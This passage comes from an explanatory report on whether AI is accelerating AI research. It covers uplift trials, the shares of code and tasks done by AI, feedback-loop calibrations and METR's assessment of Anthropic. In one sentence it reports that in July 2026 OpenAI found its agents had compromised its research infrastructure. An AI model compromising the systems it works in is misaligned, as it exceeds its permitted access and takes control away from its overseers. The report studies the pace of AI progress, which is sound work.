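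Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to attempt the same tasks with the same coding assistant. They compared each AI system with the best human attempt on each task. If the best human attempt used 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the AI system used 20, the system's compute multiplier is 2.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

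The apparent acceleration does not show up in the quality of the final results. Measured by improvement over a simple starting solution, quality doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no significant change in pace. The two measures can diverge because progress within an attempt usually slows down. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that does slightly better early on can match the expert's final score in half the time. The multiplier matters more for estimating how far AI can stretch a fixed stock of chips, while final quality matters more for judging how good its discoveries are.

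TasteVal's tasks also have quick, accurate scores, which help AI systems. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also put the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the scores visible.

Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated experiments to check whether a gain was due to chance, whereas the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any smaller gain. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system look for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts invented nothing either, and most of their submissions combined known methods. Eight tasks limited to 40 hours on a single chip are unlikely to produce an advance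 as important as the transformer.

### Where AI systems still fail

Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Unlike TasteVal's tasks, debugging often has no score that rises as the researcher gets closer to a fix. A wrong guess about the cause of a fault may leave the program as broken as before.

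AI agents' success rates also vary across the work that companies delegate to them. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve checking on a training run but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

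AI is also weak at judging research proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs about AI safety. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their choices 60% of the time. Another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time, and random guessing would agree 50% of the time. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a recent paper, proposed five cheap experiments and predicted the outcomes. They were worse at judging their proposals than at making them, and working in teams did not measurably improve the proposals.

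TASTE scores models on their agreement with human researchers, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Studies that check predictions against results avoid this problem. Chan and colleagues cite one in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

### What people get done with AI

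Even a correct answer may not save anyone time. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of SWE-bench, a popular programming test, which found that many AI solutions that pass its automatic checks would not be good enough for the software projects involved to accept. Someone would have to rewrite them, and the test score doesn't include the time that would take.

METR directly measured AI's effect on developers' speed in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Their uplift, meaning their speed with AI divided by their speed without it, was about 0.84. They believed it was 1.25, an overestimate by a factor of 1.5.

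AI tools have since improved, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that the tools now speed developers up considerably. But the improvement also made the experiment unreliable, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help most, rather than risk having to do that work without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the others. AI would cut the total from 40 hours to 30, an uplift of 1.33. If the developer leaves the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial would show no uplift.

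Many developers also run several agents at once. If three tasks that would each take four hours by hand run in parallel and all finish after five hours, the developer has done 12 hours' work in five, an uplift of 2.4. A trial that times each task separately would record a slowdown, because each took five hours instead of four.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own estimates. Respondents to a 2026 survey estimated the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. If they overestimated it as much as the developers in the 2025 trial did, the true range would be about 0.9 to 1.3 times. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to newer tools, but an error that large would change the conclusion about whether AI was making much difference.

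People may overestimate their uplift from AI because they notice the hour of typing it saved them more than the many short waits and corrections. Work that takes less effort can also feel faster even when it isn't. When people use AI for a task they would otherwise have skipped, such as polishing a chart for an internal meeting, they may count the full time it would have taken by hand as time saved. Employees of AI companies have a further reason for optimism because they are judging their employer's product.

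Asking people what they would give up for AI agents may produce a better estimate than asking how much faster the agents make them. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to its best agents, and the median answer was 40% of the headcount. If the remaining 60% with agents could do as much as the full team without them, the uplift would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The answers are still opinions, but people may think harder about losing colleagues than about a percentage speedup.

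### Who does the work

AI companies' own records show much larger changes. Anthropic reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. If researchers used to spend a quarter of their time writing code, and AI now writes 80% of it instantly, they save a fifth of their time and research goes 1.25 times as fast. AI systems may also write more code than a person would for the same job, which raises their share without getting more done.

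OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the amount of code, one of its own figures, is easy to measure but hard to interpret. The number of experiments per researcher tracks actual progress more closely, and it reached a record at OpenAI in August 2026. But the company's compute had also grown, and more chips would allow more experiments even without better AI.

Anthropic has a more ambitious measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the time a person would need for it, so fixing a typo counts for much less than a week of experiments. Chan and colleagues report that Claude's share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, and The Rundown AI puts it at under 1% in February.

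Claude itself supplied some of the ratings, and the total would be too high if it overrated its own contribution. The share could also rise without AI taking over any human work. Suppose a team does 100 hours of research a week, and Claude then adds tasks worth another 35 hours that nobody would otherwise have done. If the measure counts these tasks, Claude's share is 35 out of 135 hours, or 26%, even though people are doing as much as before.

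A choice of measure can move AI's share from almost everything to almost nothing:

| What is counted | Where and when | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code | Anthropic, May 2026 | over 80% |
| Working hours of people and agents | OpenAI, August 2026 | 76% |
| Research tasks led by AI, weighted by human time | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% |
| Decisions about research agendas and budgets | Four leading companies, early 2026 | no evidence of any |

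The second row follows from OpenAI's statement that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Time spent on a failed approach adds as much to this total as time spent on a successful one. The last row comes from a METR risk assessment that *rTaste* cites, and it agrees with OpenAI's finding that high-level planning made up a minimal part of what its agents wrote.

OpenAI also records its agents' success rate. Between March and October 2026, that rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In the figures up to July, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

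Researchers also changed what they delegated, which could explain part of the improvement. Suppose they give agents equal numbers of training-run checks and complex inference coding tasks. At the success rates that Udinmwen reports, the agents succeed 52% of the time. If researchers learn from experience and raise the share of checks to three quarters, the rate rises to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. To rule this out, a company would have to give successive models the same set of tasks.

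Outsiders can rarely check such records. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it.

### What a stall would look like

Anthropic's measure provides a simple test of whether automation has stalled. Claude's share of the work rose from 1% to 26% in five months, so the ratio of work that Claude led to all other work grew about 35-fold, doubling roughly once a month. At that rate, the share would reach about 85% by December 2026. The doubling will probably slow down, since companies automate the easiest tasks first. But if the share were still below 40% at the end of 2027, after at least two new generations of models, automation would have stalled. The 40%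 threshold is only one reasonable choice, and Anthropic would have to keep the same definition and weights throughout.

AI's share of research work could also stop rising because a company restricted its agents. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. If AI's share fell after such a decision, the fall would reflect the company's caution rather than a limit to what AI can do.

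Retesting failed tasks would give a quicker and clearer answer. A company could save 200 research tasks that its agents failed and its researchers later completed, and try each new model on them. It should also rerun the old model, because it will solve some of them by luck. If two new generations in a row did no better than the old model's rerun, automation would have stalled on that kind of work, even if agents were running for more hours than ever.

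Sceptics such as Lambert expect a partial stall, in which AI takes over everything except the judgement of the best researchers. If they are right, time horizons on checkable tasks will keep doubling, but METR's staff will still find AI-designed tests useless and agents will still do almost no high-level planning. There is already a little evidence against such a stall. OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

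## Combining the estimates into one condition

A strong link in the feedback loop can make up for a weak one, so no single measurement can show whether the loop sustains itself. For example, low returns to research effort would matter less if each new model made researchers far more productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine the links into one condition. They say that estimating this condition is arguably the most important empirical task for judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur.

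### Once round the loop

The condition follows an improvement in algorithms once round the loop. The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency measures how much an AI system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises when efficiency rises and training compute stays the same. The response of research effort to capability measures how much more research a company can do, with the same staff and chips, when its models gain one ECI point. The returns to research effort, r, measure how far that extra effort eventually raises efficiency. Effort here combines human researchers, AI labour and experiment compute. Acceleration sustains itself if:

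r × response of research effort × response of capability > 1

Suppose the product is 0.59 and someone finds a trick that makes algorithms 10% more efficient. The loop eventually adds another 5.9%, then 3.5%, then 2.1%, and the total levels off at about 24%. If the product were 1.2, the additions would be 12%, 14.4%, 17.3% and so on, and the total would not level off.

A product below 1 can therefore still speed up research substantially. At 0.59, the loop multiplies the effect of any outside improvement by about 2.4, and progress could more than double its pace as long as companies kept adding staff and chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which could happen whether the product is above or below 1.

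### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues base r on the estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff numbers and experiment compute have also each grown about threefold a year, so r is 1.

They use 6.5 for the response of capability, which is the slope of a line relating models' ECI scores to the logarithm of their training compute. This assumes better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. A 1% gain in efficiency then adds 0.065 ECI points, and a doubling adds about 4.5.

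With those two values, the product exceeds 1 if each ECI point adds more than about 15% to research effort (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research over 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers faster, so the researchers assume an uplift of 1, meaning no speedup. For Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, they use an uplift of about 4, which Anthropic's staff reported in a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59, so the loop would not sustain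 itself.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold uplift would mean a gain of 4% per point and a product of about 0.28. The calculation also mixes two models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8. If its ECI score is also higher, the gain per point is below 9%.

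Averaging can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose uplift was only 1.1 after the first eight points and reached 4 after the next eight. The gain would have been about 1% a point at first and 18% a point later, so the loop could have crossed the threshold even though the average over all sixteen points was 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

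Whitfill and Cunningham, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link from capability to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain, and they think the evidence doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much one input matters

The verdict depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which published estimates differ widely. If research effort still grows threefold a year and the other two numbers stay the same, the results are:

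| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | r | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 1.23 |

The product reaches 1 at about 6.5-fold a year. So Ho's 2024 estimate for pretraining puts the loop well below the threshold, and his 2026 best guess for all of training puts it above.

However, the tenfold rate doesn't fit well with the other inputs. If the response of capability is 6.5, algorithms that improve tenfold a year add 15 ECI points a year, even with no growth in training compute. Claude gained 16 points in a little over a year, and larger training runs presumably account for some of that. If the tenfold rate is right, the response of capability is probably 5 or less, which would lower the product to about 0.94, too close to 1 to support either side.

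The figure of 6.5 is also weak because, if algorithms help more in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better algorithms are not equivalent to more compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms help only up to the level that the available training compute can exploit. Beyond that level, capability would not respond to better algorithms, so the product would be zero however productive the researchers were.

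### The hundredfold rise at OpenAI

The calibration also assumes that research effort grows only threefold a year. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports the 100-fold rise in coding inference's share of research compute, along with a rise of about 22-fold in tokens used by agents across the company. If AI labour is part of research effort, effort has been growing faster than the calibration assumes.

How much faster depends on the size of the share, which the announcement doesn't give. A share that rises from 0.01% to 1% grows 100-fold but adds only about 1% to effort. The table assumes that AI labour's share of all research spending also rose 100-fold, and that algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year.

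| AI labour's share of research spending after the rise | Extra research effort | r | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 35% | 0.65 | 0.38 |

A company that puts in more effort and gets no more progress has lower returns. But efficiency may not have kept growing at the old rate. In the last row, effort would be growing about 5.4-fold a year, and if efficiency growth had sped up to match, r would still be 1. Combining the new growth of effort with the old rate of progress would make r look too low. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing an estimate of progress from 2024 with the growth of effort before coding agents took off.

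The formula for r also requires a steady pace of progress, which a sudden rise in AI labour would disturb. OpenAI cautions that such adoption figures do not measure research progress, and wrote in September that overall progress would probably lag behind them.

### Why Naam's loop is weaker

Naam (2026) uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and reaches a much more sceptical answer. Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a product between 0.1 and 0.2. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger (1/0.59).

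The response of research effort is enough to explain the gap. A fourfold uplift applies to people's work, which is only one input to research. If labour makes up a third of research effort and experiment compute the rest, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, making labour four times as productive raises effort by only about 59%, or 2.9% for each of the 16 ECI points. The product is then 0.19, and the loop would have to be about 5.3 times stronger for the product to reach 1.

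Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate this response without surveys, by multiplying AI labour's share of research spending by γ, the value of better AI researchers relative to more of them. Estimates of γ run from 0.15 to 0.3, so one ECI point is equivalent to roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If a company spends 10% of its research budget on AI labour, one point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%. The product is between 0.10 and 0.20, which matches Naam's range.

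Extending the calculation to larger shares, with r at 1 and the response of capability at 6.5, shows what would have to change:

| AI labour's share of research spending | Research effort added by one ECI point | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5–3% | 0.10–0.20 |
| One third | 5–10% | 0.33–0.65 |
| Two thirds | 10–20% | 0.65–1.30 |
| All of it | 15–30% | 0.98–1.95 |

Suppose AI did all the research labour at a company, but experiments still used two thirds of the budget. The product would be between 0.33 and 0.65, so progress would not keep accelerating on its own.

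Like the spending weights behind r, this method assumes that companies divide their budgets sensibly. But AI labour could be worth much more than its share of the budget while staff are still learning to use a new tool. The estimates of γ also combine two studies of different tasks and older models. If the share is rising as fast as OpenAI's figures suggest, any estimate based on 10% will soon be out of date. Naam expects very rapid progress anyway, and grants that he could be wrong, as many forecasters who underestimated AI have been.

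The table includes only the gain from making AI researchers more capable. Better algorithms can also make them cheaper to run, so the same chips can run more of them. If running costs fell as fast as training costs, this would add about 0.1 to the product for every 10% of research spending that goes to AI labour. The product would then reach 1 when AI labour's share of research spending reached somewhere between 34% and 51%.

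A METR test suggests that adding more AI labour may bring much less than this. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that the loop through cheaper AI labour is currently weak, though the test covered one well-studied problem and the agents' results came from a single run.

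### The loop as a reproduction number

Epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share that survives) / growing difficulty

The potential gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Part of this gain is lost, for example when reviewers reject AI-written code or no chips are free to test it. The growing difficulty is how much harder the same improvement makes further progress. The reproduction number is the gain that survives divided by the growing difficulty. If an improvement could make research 20% more productive, half of that survives, and further progress gets 8% harder, the reproduction number is 0.10/0.08, or 1.25. When this number is above 1, small gains grow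 from one development cycle to the next.

If capability is measured by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, this is the same condition as Cunningham and colleagues', so their 0.59 is also a reproduction number. Burtsev also accounts separately for losses and delays. Suppose AI agents come up with twice as many useful ideas but human reviewers can handle no more than before. The potential gain doubles, but the share that survives is cut in half, so the loop is no stronger. A company could look for this bottleneck by tracking how many of its agents' improvements end up in the next model.

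The delay is the time an improvement takes to produce a better AI researcher. It limits how fast the gains can grow, much as in Ord's argument about generation time, but it doesn't affect whether the reproduction number is above 1. If that number is 1.2, gains double after about four cycles. That takes almost two years if a cycle lasts six months and almost one year if it lasts three, no matter how many researchers the company adds.

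Burtsev also warns that a loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may at first look like an ordinary good year. Weak loops at different companies can combine, as those for software and chips can. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's ideas and tools, their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

Burtsev proposes an observable scale that tracks the lowest cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a given standard, at constant prices for chips and labour. Unlike the ECI, this scale has a natural unit, because halving the cost means the same thing at any level. The scale alone would not give the reproduction number, because researchers would still have to show that cheaper research tasks led to better successors. Burtsev's simulations use illustrative values, so the framework defines what to measure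 but does not yet provide an estimate.

### Narrow and broad capability

The ECI measures capability as a single quantity, but only some abilities help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these abilities narrow, and those that matter to the wider economy broad. Only narrow capability enters the condition for an acceleration in algorithmic efficiency.

Whether broad capability would speed up as well depends on how much each gain in efficiency adds to it. Suppose three successive doublings of efficiency take 12, 10 and 8 months, and add 6, 4 and 2 points to broad capability. Broad capability then rises by 0.5 points a month during the first doubling, 0.4 during the second and 0.25 during the third, so its growth slows even as algorithms improve faster. This could happen if, for example, good data on practical work were scarce.

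Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, mainly in work that is easy to check, is more likely in the near term. The acceleration could also spread to other work. For example, an AI system optimizing only for higher benchmark scores might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

The distinction affects which observations count as evidence. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. That result is almost no evidence about whether a narrow loop is getting stronger inside AI companies. A series of mathematical proofs by AI systems would not show that they were about to get much better at managing people.

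### What companies could publish

The calibration leans on one survey and a growth rate from 2024 because AI companies keep most of the relevant figures private. Cunningham and colleagues identify three main gaps: how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending divides between inputs, and how much AI contributes to research, such as its share of technical advances. Their requests go into more detail:

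| What it would help measure | What they ask for |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training |
| Growth of research effort | Staff numbers by seniority and role; compute for experiments and for AI labour, by research area and year; total research spending with a price index |
| Whether labour can replace compute | Trials with randomly assigned staff and compute, or surveys of research managers |
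| Response of research effort | Randomised trials of more capable models; AI systems' results on real training problems; returns on spending on agents, people and mixed teams; interviews with staff about AI's weaknesses |
| Response of capability | Efficiency gains at several scales of training; up-to-date figures on how scores rise with compute |
| Loops through revenue and data | Spending on data; revenue over time; how better models affect the cost of raising money; AI use linked to firms' output |

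The price index is needed because compute gets cheaper while wages don't. If a company spends twice as much on research and its inputs cost 20% less on average, its effort has risen 2.5-fold.

Some of this information has begun to appear. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, compares the use of agents with the cost of human labour and includes an OpenAI version of the ECI. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of agents at the prices customers would pay. This gives a rough estimate of spending on AI labour, though running the agents may cost OpenAI much less. Naam calls on Anthropic to publish similarly detailed figures.

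The most useful item on the list may be the randomised trial of more capable models. Most uplift studies compare working with AI to working without it, but the condition depends on the benefit of a better model over a slightly worse one. A company could randomly assign teams to two models about five ECI points apart and count the improvements they find over several months. A gain of 9% per point would make the teams with the better model about 1.5 times as productive, and a gain of 15% per point about twice as productive. The comparison would have to include the cost of experiments, because the teams with the better model might find more improvements only by using more chips.

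## Whether progress inside AI companies has sped up

Outsiders can't yet measure every link of the feedback loop, but someone with access to a company's records can check whether its models are improving faster than they used to. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

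### What METR examined

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a team at Anthropic equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

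Anthropic also shared the benchmark scores of models it had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated these models by the day most employees could start using them, which put them on the same timeline as public models. METR did not ask to try the models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

### A bend in the trend

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so nobody can directly compare AECI scores with public ECI scores.

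To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

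The index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so a doubled slope means that the yearly growth factor of effective compute has been roughly squared. If effective compute had been growing 14-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation with round numbers, it would now grow 14 × 14, or 196-fold, a year.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger uncertainty comes from the scale, whose units are arbitrary. Recent gains look larger if the scale spreads hard tasks further apart. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

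When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look larger than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the combined figure the less reliable of the two.

Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the speedup. Suppose its underlying progress is a steady one point a month, but delays leave it three points behind in October 2025. It would have gained 16 points in 19 months, or about 10 a year. If it made up the shortfall over the next year, it would gain 15 points, and its pace would appear to rise 1.5-fold even though the underlying rate hadn't changed. The shortfall would have to be about five months of progress to produce a ratio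 of 1.9 in this way.

Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it, instead of a lasting speedup. An unusually large training run could cause such a jump. The unreleased models make this explanation less likely because they continue the faster trend. Including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the tests on those models.

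Most of METR's team estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, based on the redacted evidence as well as the index. METR said it would not have been surprised by a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and a gradable result. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work. If AI companies are getting better at training models on tasks that a program can check, the index could rise twice as fast while the models' judgement about research improves no faster than before.

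### From faster progress to faster researchers

We can't tell what caused an acceleration from the trend alone. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, including its own index and METR's time horizon, which seemed to come from reasoning models rather than from AI doing research.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen only 1.2-fold without AI. The 80% is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest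 factor.

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses three steps to estimate how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The first step accounts for growth in training compute, which AI researchers don't speed up. In the example with round numbers, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold. For effective compute to grow 196-fold a year while training compute grows fourfold, efficiency has to grow 49-fold. That is 5.6 doublings a year instead of 1.8, so algorithms must improve about three times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 times because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

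The second step allows for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute keeps to its old trend, doubling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. A speedup of between two and three times therefore requires a labour uplift of between 4 and 9.

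The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Anthropic used to offset this by hiring, but its human workforce is still growing at about the old rate, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of faster progress, the uplift is now about 10, though she says it could be substantially higher or lower.

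Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to putting researchers in a bubble where they live through ten days for every day outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same idea to define an uplift of 4 as the point where Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI tools and have all its technical employees do four hours of fully productive work in every hour, in everything they do.

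### What the staff report

In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees answered with emoji reactions. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. Cotra finds it striking how close this is to her estimate of 10.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because both numbers are so uncertain. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and had warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated their uplift by a factor of 1.5. The same correction would lower 12 to 8, which is still within Cotra's range of 4 to 9, but nobody knows whether it applies to these employees. The employees may also have been thinking mostly of the tasks they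 use AI for.

Records of code support a lower figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), giving a personal view that some colleagues at METR dispute, calculates that the increase implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. If a researcher's output scales with the amount of code to the power of 0.4, and everything else stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. Kwa's calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful because AI systems often write more code than a job needs.

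### Whether more chips did part of the work

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) mainly challenges METR's figure of 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Some of the acceleration would then come from the extra compute.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt that resembles Cotra's, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. If AI multiplies labour by some factor and Anthropic multiplies experiment compute by the same factor, labour gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. METR had already attributed 20% of the acceleration to other causes. Dividing the remaining 80% in these proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

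METR's finding about compute doesn't resolve this, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, not in experiment compute. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, METR's only other statement on the subject was that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli replies that there is no bottleneck because Anthropic can add more compute. One researcher METR interviewed described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

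The weak point, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is the assumption that each extra chip costs the same. Anthropic has to buy the chips or take them away from training and from paying customers, and the cost may climb as it takes more. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share would reach 80% if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute. Anthropic's experiment compute would then have doubled less than a third as many times as is optimal under the simple model. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, since Anthropic must think about its chips constantly. Still, Tadepalli is inferring what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, and figures on its experiment compute would be much better evidence.

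The dispute also affects Cotra's conversion, which assumes that experiment compute kept to its old trend. The table shows the uplift needed under different assumptions, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

| Exponent on labour | Experiment compute | Uplift for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | Uplift for 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Cotra) | Old trend | 4 | 9 |
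| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | Old trend | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.33 (OpenAI's spending shares) | Old trend | 8 | 27 |
| Any of these | Rises in step with uplift | 2 | 3 |

If Tadepalli is right about compute, an uplift of 2 to 3 is enough to explain the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff overestimate their own uplift by a factor of four or more. If they really are ten times as fast, compute can't have risen to match, because by Greenblatt's formula tenfold labour alone would make algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast, which is already more than METR's central estimate requires.

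Whether 80% or 44% is the right share for AI depends partly on the question. Without AI tools, Anthropic would have had less reason to add experiment compute, so one can attribute both effects to AI. But a software intelligence explosion takes place on a fixed stock of chips, so Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is better for studying one. If AI and extra compute together made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, the same AI would have made them improve only about 1.7 times as fast with the chips held fixed.

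### Google's steadier record

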